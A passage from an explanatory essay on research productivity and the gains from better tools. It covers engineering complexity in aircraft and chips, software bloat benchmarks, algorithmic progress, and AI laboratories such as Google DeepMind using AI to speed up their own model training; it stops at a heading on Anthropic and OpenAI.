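The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David, suggested that the gains might come late, as they had with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Factory owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in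 the 1920s.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts computers also pays to retrain its staff and redesign its work. Statisticians count these costs, but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm uses what it has learned. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that adjusting for such computer-related investment made American productivity in 2017 about 16 per cent higher than the official figure. Spread over 30 years, this adds half a percentage point a year.

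A delay of fixed length can't explain the fall in research productivity. If discoveries always take 20 years to affect the economy, we should compare the growth of the 1950s with the research of the 1930s, and the growth of the 2000s with the research of the 1980s. Research effort grew greatly between the 1930s and the 1980s, so research productivity still falls. It could have stayed constant only if today's growth came from no more research than was done in the 1930s, which would require the delay to lengthen by about a year every year. Slow adoption can't explain the results for chips either, because a new chip has its extra transistors before users change how they work.

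The best evidence to distinguish delay from damping would come from a long period in which research effort stopped growing. Under damping with an exponent of −2, growth of 1.5 per cent would fall to about 0.8 per cent within 20 years. Under a 20-year delay, growth would continue at its old rate or rise as earlier research paid off. American research effort has never levelled off for long enough to test this, but individual industries might provide a test. Records of when each laboratory or firm adopted a tool and when it reorganised its work would also help, because if the delay argument is right, output per researcher should rise after the reorganisation.

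American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. The gains that Solow had found missing seem to have arrived in the second period, but growth then returned to about 1.5 per cent a year until 2019. A temporary surge fits an invention that raises only the constant c, so the gains in this case were both late and damped.

Growth picked up again to between 2 and 3 per cent in 2024 and 2025. This may reflect early gains from AI or a recovery from the pandemic, but two years are too few to tell. If growth rose permanently from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent with no increase in research effort, research productivity would be 1.7 times as high, which would undo about ten years of its decline.

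## Evidence from engineering: the complexity of aircraft, chips and large programs

Allen and Greaves's complexity brake was about understanding nature, but engineers also create complexity, which may offset part of what better tools save. Engineers record part counts, development time and cost, and these records can show whether their tools keep pace with this complexity.

If any two parts of a machine can affect each other, n parts have n(n−1)/2 possible interactions. Ten parts have 45 and a hundred have 4,950, so engineers have 110 times as many pairs to check. Even with a tool that makes checking ten times as fast, the work takes them 11 times as long.

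Engineers avoid most of this work by dividing a system into modules. Suppose they split the 100 parts into ten modules of ten, which affect one another only through agreed connections. Each module contains 45 pairs of parts, so the ten modules contain 450, and there are also 45 pairs of modules. Engineers then have 495 pairs to check instead of 4,950. But if a motor in one module heats a sensor in another, they must check pairs of parts across modules again.

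*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011) models how interactions between components slow improvement. Each component interacts with d − 1 others, forming a cluster of d. Engineers change a cluster at random and keep the change only if the cluster gets cheaper. In the simplest version, halving the cost multiplies the total number of attempts by 2<sup>d</sup>, so the total doubles if d is 1 and rises eightfold if d is 3. If attempts come at a steady rate and we measure performance by what a dollar buys, this is the growth equation with an exponent e of 1 − d. Clusters of three give −2, which happens to match Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy.

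In this model, modular design lowers d and so raises the exponent, whereas a tool that only speeds up the attempts raises the constant c. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021) also find an advantage in modular design. In the economic model of *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, a complex product needs many inputs that all have to work. If each input works 99 per cent of the time, a product that needs 100 of them works 37 per cent of the time, and one that needs 200 works 13 per cent of the time. Benzell and Brynjolfsson conclude that dividing products into modules matters as much for long-term growth as innovation does.

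### Large programs

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, thought software was unusually hard to simplify. Programmers turn repeated parts into a single shared one, so the parts that remain are all different. Programs also have to fit arbitrary rules that other people and systems impose, and users of a successful program keep asking for changes.

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, distinguished the essential work of programming, which is deciding what a program should do and how its concepts fit together, from the accidental work of expressing this in a programming language and making it run within a machine's limits. Earlier breakthroughs had mostly reduced the accidental work. By most estimates, high-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive by freeing them from describing each operation of the machine. Time-sharing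 had cut the wait for a computer's response, but people notice no further improvement once the wait is under about a tenth of a second.

Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He argued, following Amdahl's law, that eliminating the accidental work can bring a tenfold gain only if it takes at least nine-tenths of a programmer's time. He doubted that it took so much, but he didn't measure it. He also thought that many smaller innovations could together bring a tenfold gain.

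Manny Lehman, who studied the growth of OS/360 at IBM with László Belady, proposed a set of laws about programs that people use in their work. Such a program must keep changing or it becomes less useful, and it gets more complex as it changes unless programmers work to prevent this. In 1996 Władysław Turski, who worked with Lehman, suggested that each release adds an amount inversely proportional to the square of the program's size. A program that has doubled in size then grows only a quarter as much per release, which is again an exponent of −2 if the effort per release stays the same.

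Turski's formula fitted some commercial programs fairly well, but Linux is a counterexample. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the core of this operating system had been growing faster and faster, roughly with the square of time. Linux's modular design may explain the difference, since more than half of its code consisted of drivers, which control particular devices and are largely independent of one another. But the number of contributors was also rising, and lines of code don't measure how useful a program is.

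Brooks's decade ended in 1996 without a tenfold gain from any single method. AI coding tools are the most serious challenge to his reasoning since then. He expected little from AI partly because speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems used unrelated techniques, and he couldn't see how recognising images would help a programmer. But a language model can work on both text and code, and it can suggest a design or look for conceptual mistakes, which Brooks counted as essential work. The limit on productivity gains then depends on how much of the job people still have to do, including deciding what they want.

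A tenfold gain would cut the time for a piece of work by 90 per cent. METR's second trial suggested a far smaller saving, but its estimates were unreliable and the tools have improved since, so the trial can't show whether Brooks's limit still holds.

### The price of a fighter aircraft

Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Pentagon official, noticed in 1979 that the price of American military aircraft had quadrupled every ten years since 1910. He joked that at that rate the entire defence budget of 2054 would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share. He argued that the price seemed to depend more on the date than on speed, weight or manoeuvrability, because designers packed each new technology into the next model.

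Augustine hadn't adjusted his figures for inflation. Eskew, in *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length*, did so for 17 aircraft that entered service between 1950 and 1980, and found that the price rose by 5 per cent a year. After he accounted for weight, speed and the number built each year, 3.3 per cent a year remained unexplained. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, studied 23 aircraft up to the F-35 and found that the price rose by 6.6 per cent a year after inflation, and the price per pound by 4.4 per cent.

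| Generation of jet fighter | Average year of entering service | Estimated price at 30,000 pounds (2018 dollars) | Performance score | Built per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1950 | $12 million | 3.9 | 510 |
| Second | 1957 | $21 million | 9.6 | 125 |
| Third | 1965 | $27 million | 13.4 | 110 |
| Fourth | 1977 | $51 million | 20.2 | 78 |
| 4.5 | 1999 | $80 million | not available | 39 |
| Fifth | 2011 | $113 million | not available | 33 |

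The performance score in Johnstone's data combines payload, range, speed, survivability and the ability to find targets. An aircraft with a score of 20 should do the work of two with a score of 10. Between the first and fourth generations, the score rose about fivefold and the price at a fixed weight about fourfold. Actual fighters also got heavier, so their prices rose more than fourfold. Johnstone found that these prices followed the score closely, which contradicts Augustine's claim that performance couldn't explain them. Eskew's unexplained 3.3 per cent may partly reflect electronics, which weight and speed don't capture.

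Some of the increase may also come from smaller orders. Eskew estimated that doubling annual production cuts the price by about a quarter. By that estimate, the fall from 510 aircraft a year to 33 would roughly triple the price. But the military may have ordered fewer aircraft because they were expensive, or because each could do more. According to a press account by Erwin, the research organisation RAND examined every type of military aircraft and rejected smaller orders as the explanation.

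RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) attributes the higher cost to demands for stealth and lower weight, and to government regulations. According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a news report on the study, costs had risen by 7 to 12 per cent a year, about twice the rate of inflation. The F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems and the F-35 has 130, while the share of functions managed by software rose from 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If every pair of subsystems could interact, the number of possible pairwise interactions would have risen from 105 to 8,385.

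The news report also mentions that better design tools encouraged the military to demand more performance. Engineers may therefore have become much more productive without making aircraft cheaper or quicker to develop, because customers used the gains to ask for more complicated aircraft.

Augustine's forecast failed. His curve implied a price of $6.24 billion by 2019, but Johnstone puts the actual figure at $146 million. Johnstone calculates that since 1980 prices have risen by about 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, or 1.5 times the inflation rate. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, maintains that prices have continued their rapid growth, but its figure of $140 million for the F-35 is far below the curve.

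### Longer schedules

Augustine also claimed that the time needed to design and build an aircraft had hardly changed in 40 years. Johnstone found this about right until the early 1980s, but the three fighters that entered service after 1990 took much longer than earlier ones. One of them, the F/A-18E/F, took 137 months from the start of the programme to the first delivery.

Eskew found that each extra million dollars in an aircraft's price (in 1990 dollars) was associated with 1.7 more months of development. Two aircraft that inherited technology from earlier projects took about 33 months less than expected for their prices. One of them, the F-14, used engines and electronics from the cancelled F-111B. Two aircraft are too few for a reliable estimate, but we would expect this saving if designers can build on earlier work.

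Complexity may not be the main reason for the longer schedules. Changes in defence budgets forced the F-22 programme to revise its timetable four times, and Johnstone's link between price and development time is weak if the three newest aircraft are excluded. Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004), in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, found that the time and cost of testing had also risen, largely in step with complexity, even though engineers had begun to use more simulation.

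### How chip designers kept up

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, compared aircraft with cars and computer chips in *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)* (Eremenko and Wiedenman, 2011). The slides plot the months of design and testing against complexity, measured as the number of parts plus lines of code. As complexity increased, schedules for aerospace vehicles became much longer, while those for chips stayed roughly flat.

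Costs followed a similar pattern, growing by 8 to 12 per cent a year for aerospace systems from 1960, by 4 per cent for cars, and by about zero for chips from 1970. These figures include inflation, which averaged about 4 per cent a year in the United States over the period, so cars cost about the same in real terms and chips became cheaper.

In the early 1970s, engineers still drew chip layouts by hand and cut enlarged patterns into plastic film. Over the next two decades they moved more of this work to computers. Simulation programs let them test a circuit before making it. In 1980 a textbook by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway gave designers simplified rules that let them design a chip without knowing every detail of the factory. Later, engineers could write a description of what a circuit should do, and software would choose, place and connect the components.

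Chip design is a working feedback loop, because better chips made computers faster, and faster computers ran the software that engineers used to design still more complicated chips. Intel's 8088 of 1979 had 29,000 transistors and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, so the number of possible pairs of transistors rose more than 11,000-fold. Without automation and modules, engineers could not have designed the Pentium in anything close to the time earlier chips took.

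DARPA's comparison probably makes chip designers look better than they were, because it counts a transistor, a bolt and a line of code as equally complex. Many of a chip's transistors belong to identical memory cells, which an engineer can design once and copy. Schedules can also stay flat while effort grows, because companies can hire larger teams. Each doubling of transistor density came to need 18 times as many researchers as it once did.

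The cost of designing a leading-edge chip has risen steeply. In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated it at about $51 million for the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology and $542 million for the 5-nanometre generation. The second estimate was partly a forecast and covers a complicated new chip, including its software. The later generation could fit roughly ten times as many transistors on a chip of the same size, so on these figures the design cost per transistor hardly fell.

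I-Connect007's *Accelerating Design Times for High-Performance Systems-on-Chip*, about a DARPA-funded project, also reports that complexity had kept design productivity flat. As much as half of design and checking time was spent on specialised work such as analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, and on exploring possible designs. The feedback loop in chip design still works, but its gains may now only offset the growth in complexity.

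### Designing vehicles like chips

DARPA tried to apply the chip industry's methods to military vehicles. Paul Eremenko, who managed the programme, planned to copy the industry's use of abstraction, automated design and checking by computer model, and to separate design from manufacturing (RF Globalnet, 2010). DARPA aimed to develop complex systems at least five times as fast (DARPA, *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview*). In one part of the programme, META, it sought design methods whose effort would grow no faster than the system's complexity (CPS-VO, *DARPA META Program*).

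An early trial went well. About 20,000 members of an online network and 3,000 newcomers submitted 159 designs for a support vehicle in four weeks, and a small factory built one in 14 weeks. But the vehicle was simple, and the trial used existing commercial facilities. The larger programme was supposed to end with an infantry fighting vehicle. *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post, concludes from public information that it seems to have finished without one. Even if the programme was cancelled, that wouldn't prove that the method couldn't work.

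Vehicles are harder to divide into modules than digital circuits are. A digital circuit treats a slightly distorted signal as a clean 0 or 1, so small disturbances usually don't spread. In a vehicle, parts heat one another, vibrate and cause electrical interference. Eremenko and Wiedenman warned that engineers often discover these effects only when they put the parts together. They estimated that designing the fighting vehicle would require a library of 72,500 component models that described these side effects as well as each part's normal function.

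The way a project is organised also affects its cost. SpaceX spent $400 million developing the Falcon 9 and an earlier rocket. CSIS reports that NASA used a cost model to estimate that the Falcon 9 alone would have cost $3.98 billion under the agency's usual methods, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. Both estimates are for the same rocket, so its complexity can't explain the difference. CSIS also blames high aircraft prices on mergers between manufacturers, contracts that reimburse costs, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. The contrast between chips and aircraft is therefore partly due to their different customers.

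### Diminishing returns to complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that whole societies face the same difficulty, because they solve problems by adding specialists, officials and rules that all take resources to maintain. People try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition tends to take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society has little left over for emergencies, and a shock it would once have survived can make it collapse. His best-known example is the Roman Empire, which paid for its early expansion with plunder but later had to tax its people heavily and reduce the silver in its coins to support its army and administration.

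Historians can't measure the complexity of a society, or its benefits, as precisely as the number of transistors on a chip, so it is hard to test whether returns fell before a collapse. A society can also escape falling returns for a time. Tainter allows that a new source of energy can support more complexity, and he later described how the Byzantine Empire survived by simplifying its government and army. Chips are hard to fit into any general law, because they became far more complex and also cheaper.

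Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, looked for diminishing returns in American patents. They found that the number of inventors per patent had grown and the number of patents per inventor had fallen, and they doubted that innovation would stay as productive. Benjamin Jones attributed much the same trends to the burden of knowledge.

But counting inventors doesn't measure how long they worked. Two people who each spend six months on a patent use no more labour than one who spends a year. A patent may also cover a bigger advance than it used to, and companies' reasons for patenting change. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose, which also suggests that a fall in patents per inventor needn't mean falling returns on research.

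A later study of patents, co-written by Strumsky and Lobo, is more encouraging about one part of invention. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) describes the study's approach, which treats inventions from 1790 to 2010 as combinations of technologies. The study found that inventors were introducing fewer completely new technologies but still finding new combinations at a steady rate. The formula for interactions favours inventors here, since 100 technologies make 4,950 possible pairs and one more technology adds another 100. Most of these pairs will be useless, so inventors benefit only if they can find the good ones without testing them all.

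## Evidence from computer performance: software that absorbs hardware gains

A faster chip helps people think only if their software doesn't use up all the extra speed. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, thought that most programs used up nearly all of it. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (Wirth, 1995), he recalled that in about 1970 a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, fitted into 32 kilobytes of memory, and a text editor needed 8,000 bytes. By 1995 program editors needed a hundred times as much, although they still did the simple job of inserting, deleting and moving text.

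Wirth quoted two half-serious laws. He credited Parkinson with the first, that software expands to fill the available memory. He credited Martin Reiser with the second, now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He admitted that nobody could prove or refute such general laws. His own figures are weak evidence for the second law, because they are mostly sizes rather than timings, and because editors had grown only a hundredfold while hardware, by his account, had become a thousand times as fast.

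Wirth thought that engineers could avoid the growth of software. Between 1986 and 1989 he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete system for a workstation, with about five person-years of work. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, and people used it to write documents, develop software and design circuits. Oberon is good evidence that a small system can do serious work, but it stayed small partly because its designers left out features. The basic system had no pictures or icons, which many customers wanted but Wirth considered inessential.

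Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, used the same complaint against forecasts of runaway progress. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by the website Edge in 2000, he described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it uses all available resources. He thought Moore's law had made researchers complacent, even though the problems that processors have to solve also grow.

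Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier but had to run overnight on a far faster laptop. He blamed old code, disks that had grown faster than the connections to them, and methods that take more than twice as long when the data doubles. But his newer laptop probably held many more files. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) gives growth rates for IBM's disks which imply that the data fitting on a given area rose about 130-fold between 1991 and 2000. If Lanier's files grew as much and the program ran for ten hours, it indexed 13 times as many files an hour as before, so the software hadn't used up the whole hardware gain.

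### How much of the gain reaches the user

Suppose hardware doubles in speed every two years, and the computing needed for the same task, such as opening a document, doubles every two and a half. After 20 years the hardware is 1,024 times as fast, but the task needs 256 times as much computing, so the document opens only four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how quickly the computing needed for the task grows.

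| Computing needed for the task doubles every | Increase over 20 years | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 32 times | 32 times as fast |
| 2.5 years | 256 times | 4 times as fast |
| 2 years | 1,024 times | no change |
| 1.5 years | about 10,300 times | 10 times as slow |

Taken literally, Wirth's law describes only the bottom row. The rate in that row comes from *Gates's Law*, a programmers' joke that the speed of software halves every 18 months. If the need for computing doubles every two years, users gain no speed. John Q worried that the wider economic benefits of computing might stall in the same way.

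If bloat is constant, so that programs always use ten times as much computing as they should, users lose the same factor in every generation, which lowers only the constant c in the growth equation. Bloat that keeps growing also lowers the exponent. In the document example, a 1,024-fold gain in hardware leaves the user with a 4-fold gain, which is 1,024 to the power of 0.2. If hardware speed rose in proportion to knowledge, and researchers' speed depended on nothing else, this rate of bloat would cut a, the effect of better tools, from 1 to 0.2.

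### Timing office software

Measuring bloat requires running old and new programs on the same task. *Benchmarking Microsoft Word 95-2007* (2008) tested six versions of Word on one three-year-old PC. A script started each version, opened a document, scrolled through it, saved it and closed everything, and repeated this 150 times. With their files already in memory, Word 2003 took 6.17 seconds and Word 2007 took 12.13. Just after a restart, they took 7.05 and 16.12 seconds. Part of the difference came from Word 2007's new file format, which takes less disk space but needs more computing to unpack. Earlier, between Word 97 and Word 2003, the program had become slightly faster.

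Because the PC stayed the same, the test isolates the slowdown caused by the software. If hardware speed doubles every two years, it roughly tripled between Word 2003 and Word 2007, so someone who replaced both the computer and the program might still have seen faster performance.

Randall Kennedy, who had worked at Intel, reported a worse result. According to *Fat, fatter, fattest*, the summary of his InfoWorld article, moving from Office 2000 to Office 2007 on Windows Vista raised memory use more than 12-fold and nearly tripled processing demand. HUP's *The Great Moore's Law Compensator* adds that a typical 2007 computer with Office 2007 did the same task at half the speed of a typical 2000 computer with Office 2000.

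These figures are hard to reconcile. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes about 11 times as fast in seven, so a task that needs three times as much processing should have finished sooner, unless the disk or something else was holding it up. Larus complained that Kennedy's test, OfficeBench, came with too little detail for anyone to interpret or reproduce its results. Overton (2007), who worked at Microsoft, objected to such tests on different grounds in *More on Vista vs XP performance*, arguing that Vista was never meant to run an old version of Office as fast as possible, just as most people don't buy a car for racing.

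*Moore's law and software bloat* (Cook, 2008) describes a comparison between a 1986 Macintosh and a 2007 PC. The Macintosh was slightly faster at starting up, opening Word and replacing text, though the PC would have been far faster at heavy calculation. This matched Cook's experience that routine tasks take surprisingly long while numerical software runs surprisingly fast.

Larus, a researcher at Microsoft, found that the memory and processor speed recommended for Windows grew at about the rate of Moore's law between Windows 3.1 and Vista. Windows' line count grew much more slowly, so the extra demand came largely from how the programs worked rather than their length. *OpenOffice.org obeys Moore's Law?* (2008) found that the free office suite's installed size, by contrast, had grown more slowly than disk capacity.

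### From the keyboard to the screen

Dan Luu, a programmer, felt that modern computers were slower than the ones he had used as a child. He used a high-speed camera to measure the time from when a key began to move until the character finished appearing on the screen. These are some of his results, which The Mac Observer reprinted.

| Computer | Year | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 60 |
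| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 300 |
| NeXT Cube | 1988 | 150 |
| Macintosh Color Classic | 1993 | 90 |
| Custom PC with a 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 50 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 100 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Linux, 60 Hz screen | 2017 | 90 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 200 |

By Luu's figures, data can travel round the world in 190 milliseconds, which makes the contrast between the Apple IIe and the PowerSpec with Windows striking. But the contrast exaggerates the effect of software, because the PowerSpec's video connection limited its screen to 30 updates a second. When Luu added a cheap video card that doubled this rate, the delay under Linux fell from 170 milliseconds to 90. The older machines also varied widely, and he tested whichever computers he came across, so the table isn't a fair sample of any period.

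Hardware causes some of the delay. The Apple IIe checked its keyboard 556 times a second, while modern keyboards commonly check theirs 100 to 200 times. *Measuring keyboard-to-photon latency with a light sensor* (2020) found one monitor about 30 milliseconds slower than another. A keypress also passes through several programs, each of which may have to wait its turn, and the finished image then waits in a queue before it reaches the screen. Andy Matuschak, a former Apple engineer, described this process on the iPhone to Luu and estimated that the actual work takes only a few milliseconds. The rest is mostly waiting, which a faster processor hardly shortens.

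It isn't clear how much these delays harm anyone's work. Luu argues that people can notice delays of 2 milliseconds in very simple tasks, and that longer delays make people less accurate. Ink & Switch, a research group, found some evidence that delay impairs typing, but knew of no study that measured the shortest typing delay people notice. Typists don't wait for the screen after each letter, so an extra tenth of a second per character is irritating but doesn't add up to hours, as the same delay at each step of a long calculation would.

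### One multiplication, 60,000 times as fast

Heavy calculations can take far longer than necessary when nobody has tried to make them fast. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used six steps to speed up a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. According to BestHub, the first version, written in the popular language Python, took about seven hours and achieved 0.0006 per cent of the machine's peak performance.

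| Version | Time | Gain at this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | | |
| Java | 40 minutes | 10.8 times | 11 times |
| C | 9 minutes | 4.4 times | 47 times |
| 18 processor cores at once | 70 seconds | 7.8 times | 366 times |
| Work divided to suit the chip's fastest memory | 3.8 seconds | 18.4 times | 6,727 times |
| Instructions that handle several numbers together | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 times | 23,224 times |
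| Instructions chosen by hand for the Intel chip | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 times | 62,806 times |

Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take about 32 years to give the same gain. Replacing Python with C accounts for only a factor of 47, and the other factor of about 1,300 came mostly from using parts of the machine that a simple program leaves idle. From about 2004, individual processors improved much more slowly than before, and manufacturers began to put several on each chip. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, programmers wrote most existing software as if a processor could do only one thing at a time.

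Matrix multiplication is an extreme example. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes it as a problem for which Python is completely unsuited, and predicts "very exaggerated results". The gains also depend on details. In a version Schardl presented to students in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023), switching from Python to C sped up the program 18-fold instead of 47-fold. Changing only the order of the loops then made the C program another 6.5 times as fast.

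Few scientists would run the slow version anyway. *Fast Multidimensional Matrix Multiplication on CPU from Scratch* (siboehm, 2022) reports that NumPy, a free Python library, multiplies two tables of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in about 8 milliseconds on a four-core processor. The larger tables need 64 times as much work, which would take about half a second at that rate. Specialists wrote the fast code once, and anyone can now use it with one line of Python.

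Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that most applications wouldn't gain nearly as much. Leiserson and colleagues expected improvements in software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Removing bloat can give a very large gain, but only once, because their fastest program already reached about 40 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak and could run at most 2.5 times faster on that machine.

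### What programmers buy with the speed

Larus couldn't say how much each cause of bloat contributed, because nobody had measured them systematically as software developed. Some of the extra computing clearly benefited users. The original IBM PC's text display had 4 kilobytes of memory, whereas a colour screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels needs over 5 million bytes, so drawing the same line of text takes much more work. Word checks spelling and grammar as people type, a feature Larus had come to consider essential. Checks that catch certain memory errors added about 4.5 per cent to running time in one experimental operating system.

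Wirth complained that each customer pays for every feature but uses only a few. Larus accepted that one person might use only 10 per cent of an Office program's features, but said that different people used different features and together used them all.

Layers of ready-made code can use much more computing resources than the security checks. In a sample business application from IBM, converting a date to another format took 268 calls to other pieces of code. Larus also wrote a minimal program that prints a greeting and found that it used about five times as much memory in the newer language C# as in C. According to SIGARCH, a whole number takes 24 bytes in Python instead of the usual 4, because Python stores extra information with it.

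Cheap hardware also changes programmers' habits. If they stop improving a program once it runs acceptably on a typical computer, then when typical computers become twice as fast, a program can be half as efficient and still run acceptably. Software requirements would then rise roughly in step with hardware, as they did for Windows. Wirth also blamed commercial pressure, because simplifying a program takes time and the first product on the market usually does best.

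But slow code can be a sensible choice. Suppose a biologist can write an analysis in one hour in Python or five hours in C. The Python version runs in ten minutes, and the C version is 47 times as fast, so it runs in 13 seconds. C saves time overall only if the biologist runs the analysis at least 25 times. All the figures in this example except the 47 are invented, but Python programs do tend to be shorter than C programs. Benchmarks Game (2025) compared programs for the same tasks and found a median compressed size of 585 bytes in Python and 1,121 in C.

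Programmers can also recover some speed without giving up Python's convenience. In one test in Programming Language Benchmarks' *Nim VS Python benchmarks*, standard Python 3.13 took 710 milliseconds, while PyPy, an alternative system for running Python, took 94. The compiled language Nim took 72.

In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) tells students that correctness, compatibility and ease of use can matter more than performance. He calls performance the currency with which programmers buy these qualities. The trade is easiest to defend when the programmer and the user are the same person. If a program wastes one second a day for each of its 100 million users, together they lose nearly 28,000 hours a day. The company that saved a few weeks of programming doesn't pay for those hours.

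Bloat may help fund better chips. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer in the 1990s, argued that the growth of software makes Moore's law possible because it gives people a reason to buy new computers. If he was right, bloat reduces how much users gain from each generation of hardware but brings the next one sooner, through the feedback from sales to investment that Kurzweil described.

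### Better algorithms

Software can also multiply hardware gains, because researchers find algorithms that need fewer steps. One example is linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way for a factory to meet its orders. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that one planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

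Thorsten Koch and colleagues later compared old and new programs on large collections of problems. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming roughly 9 times as fast, while computers became about 20 times as fast. For harder problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, better algorithms made solving them about 50 times as fast. Progress in linear programming seems to have slowed, although Grötschel's figures describe a single problem, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

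In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers to see whether such progress was typical. They found that about half had improved little or not at all. For problems with a million items, 30 per cent had improved at least as fast as hardware, and for problems with a billion, 43 per cent had. They compared theoretical numbers of steps, which can differ from actual running times.

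Better algorithms often help most when there is a lot of data. A simple way to sort n items takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and a better one takes about n log<sub>2</sub> n. The better method takes about 1/100 as many steps for a thousand items and about 1/50,000 as many for a million. It removes most of the worse-than-linear growth that Lanier complained about. But any method has to read each item at least once, so later improvements to sorting can't save nearly as much.

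Even a well-studied task can sometimes be done faster in special cases. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports that a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm multiplies large tables of whole numbers 8 to 30 times as fast as NumPy. The method has no such advantage for tables of decimal numbers, which most scientific calculations use.

### Where people pay for speed

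Software bloat probably absorbs much of the hardware gain in office programs, whose makers have little reason to save a user half a second. It matters much less in scientific computing and in training AI models, because the people who write or choose the software also pay for the computing. If a training run costs $100 million, cutting that cost by 10 per cent saves $10 million, enough to pay for a lot of programming.

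In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. On the central estimate, better methods cut the computing needed to an eighth in two years. If hardware speed also doubles in that time, the same training becomes 16 times as fast. An office worker whose software bloats at the rate in the document example gets about 15 per cent more speed from the same two years of hardware improvement.

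The estimate for AI training may not apply at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and published results on individual innovations explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, so a laboratory with a small budget would have gained much less than the largest companies. Further gains of this size may depend on finding another design that scales even better.

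## Evidence from AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

AI companies have a strong reason to make their software efficient, and they now use their own models to do it, as well as to write code, run experiments and find out why training runs fail. Their laboratories are the most direct test of the loop claim available today, because a model that speeds up AI research helps to build its own successor, often within months. Several rounds of the loop can therefore fit into two or three years, whereas cheaper letters might have helped someone improve the telegraph decades later.

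Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which sell the tools they are rating and decide which figures to publish. Outsiders can seldom check the records behind those figures.

### A faster routine for training Gemini

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists early examples of AI improving AI development. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better ways to train neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to find a more efficient way to multiply tables of numbers.

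Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a more general system called AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This process is close to Ashby's account of intelligence as selection. According to Google, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and sped up a routine used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

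The last result completes the feedback loop, since Gemini helped to shorten its own training. But a 23 per cent gain in the routine reduced total training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of that time. Further work on the routine could never save more than that 5 per cent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

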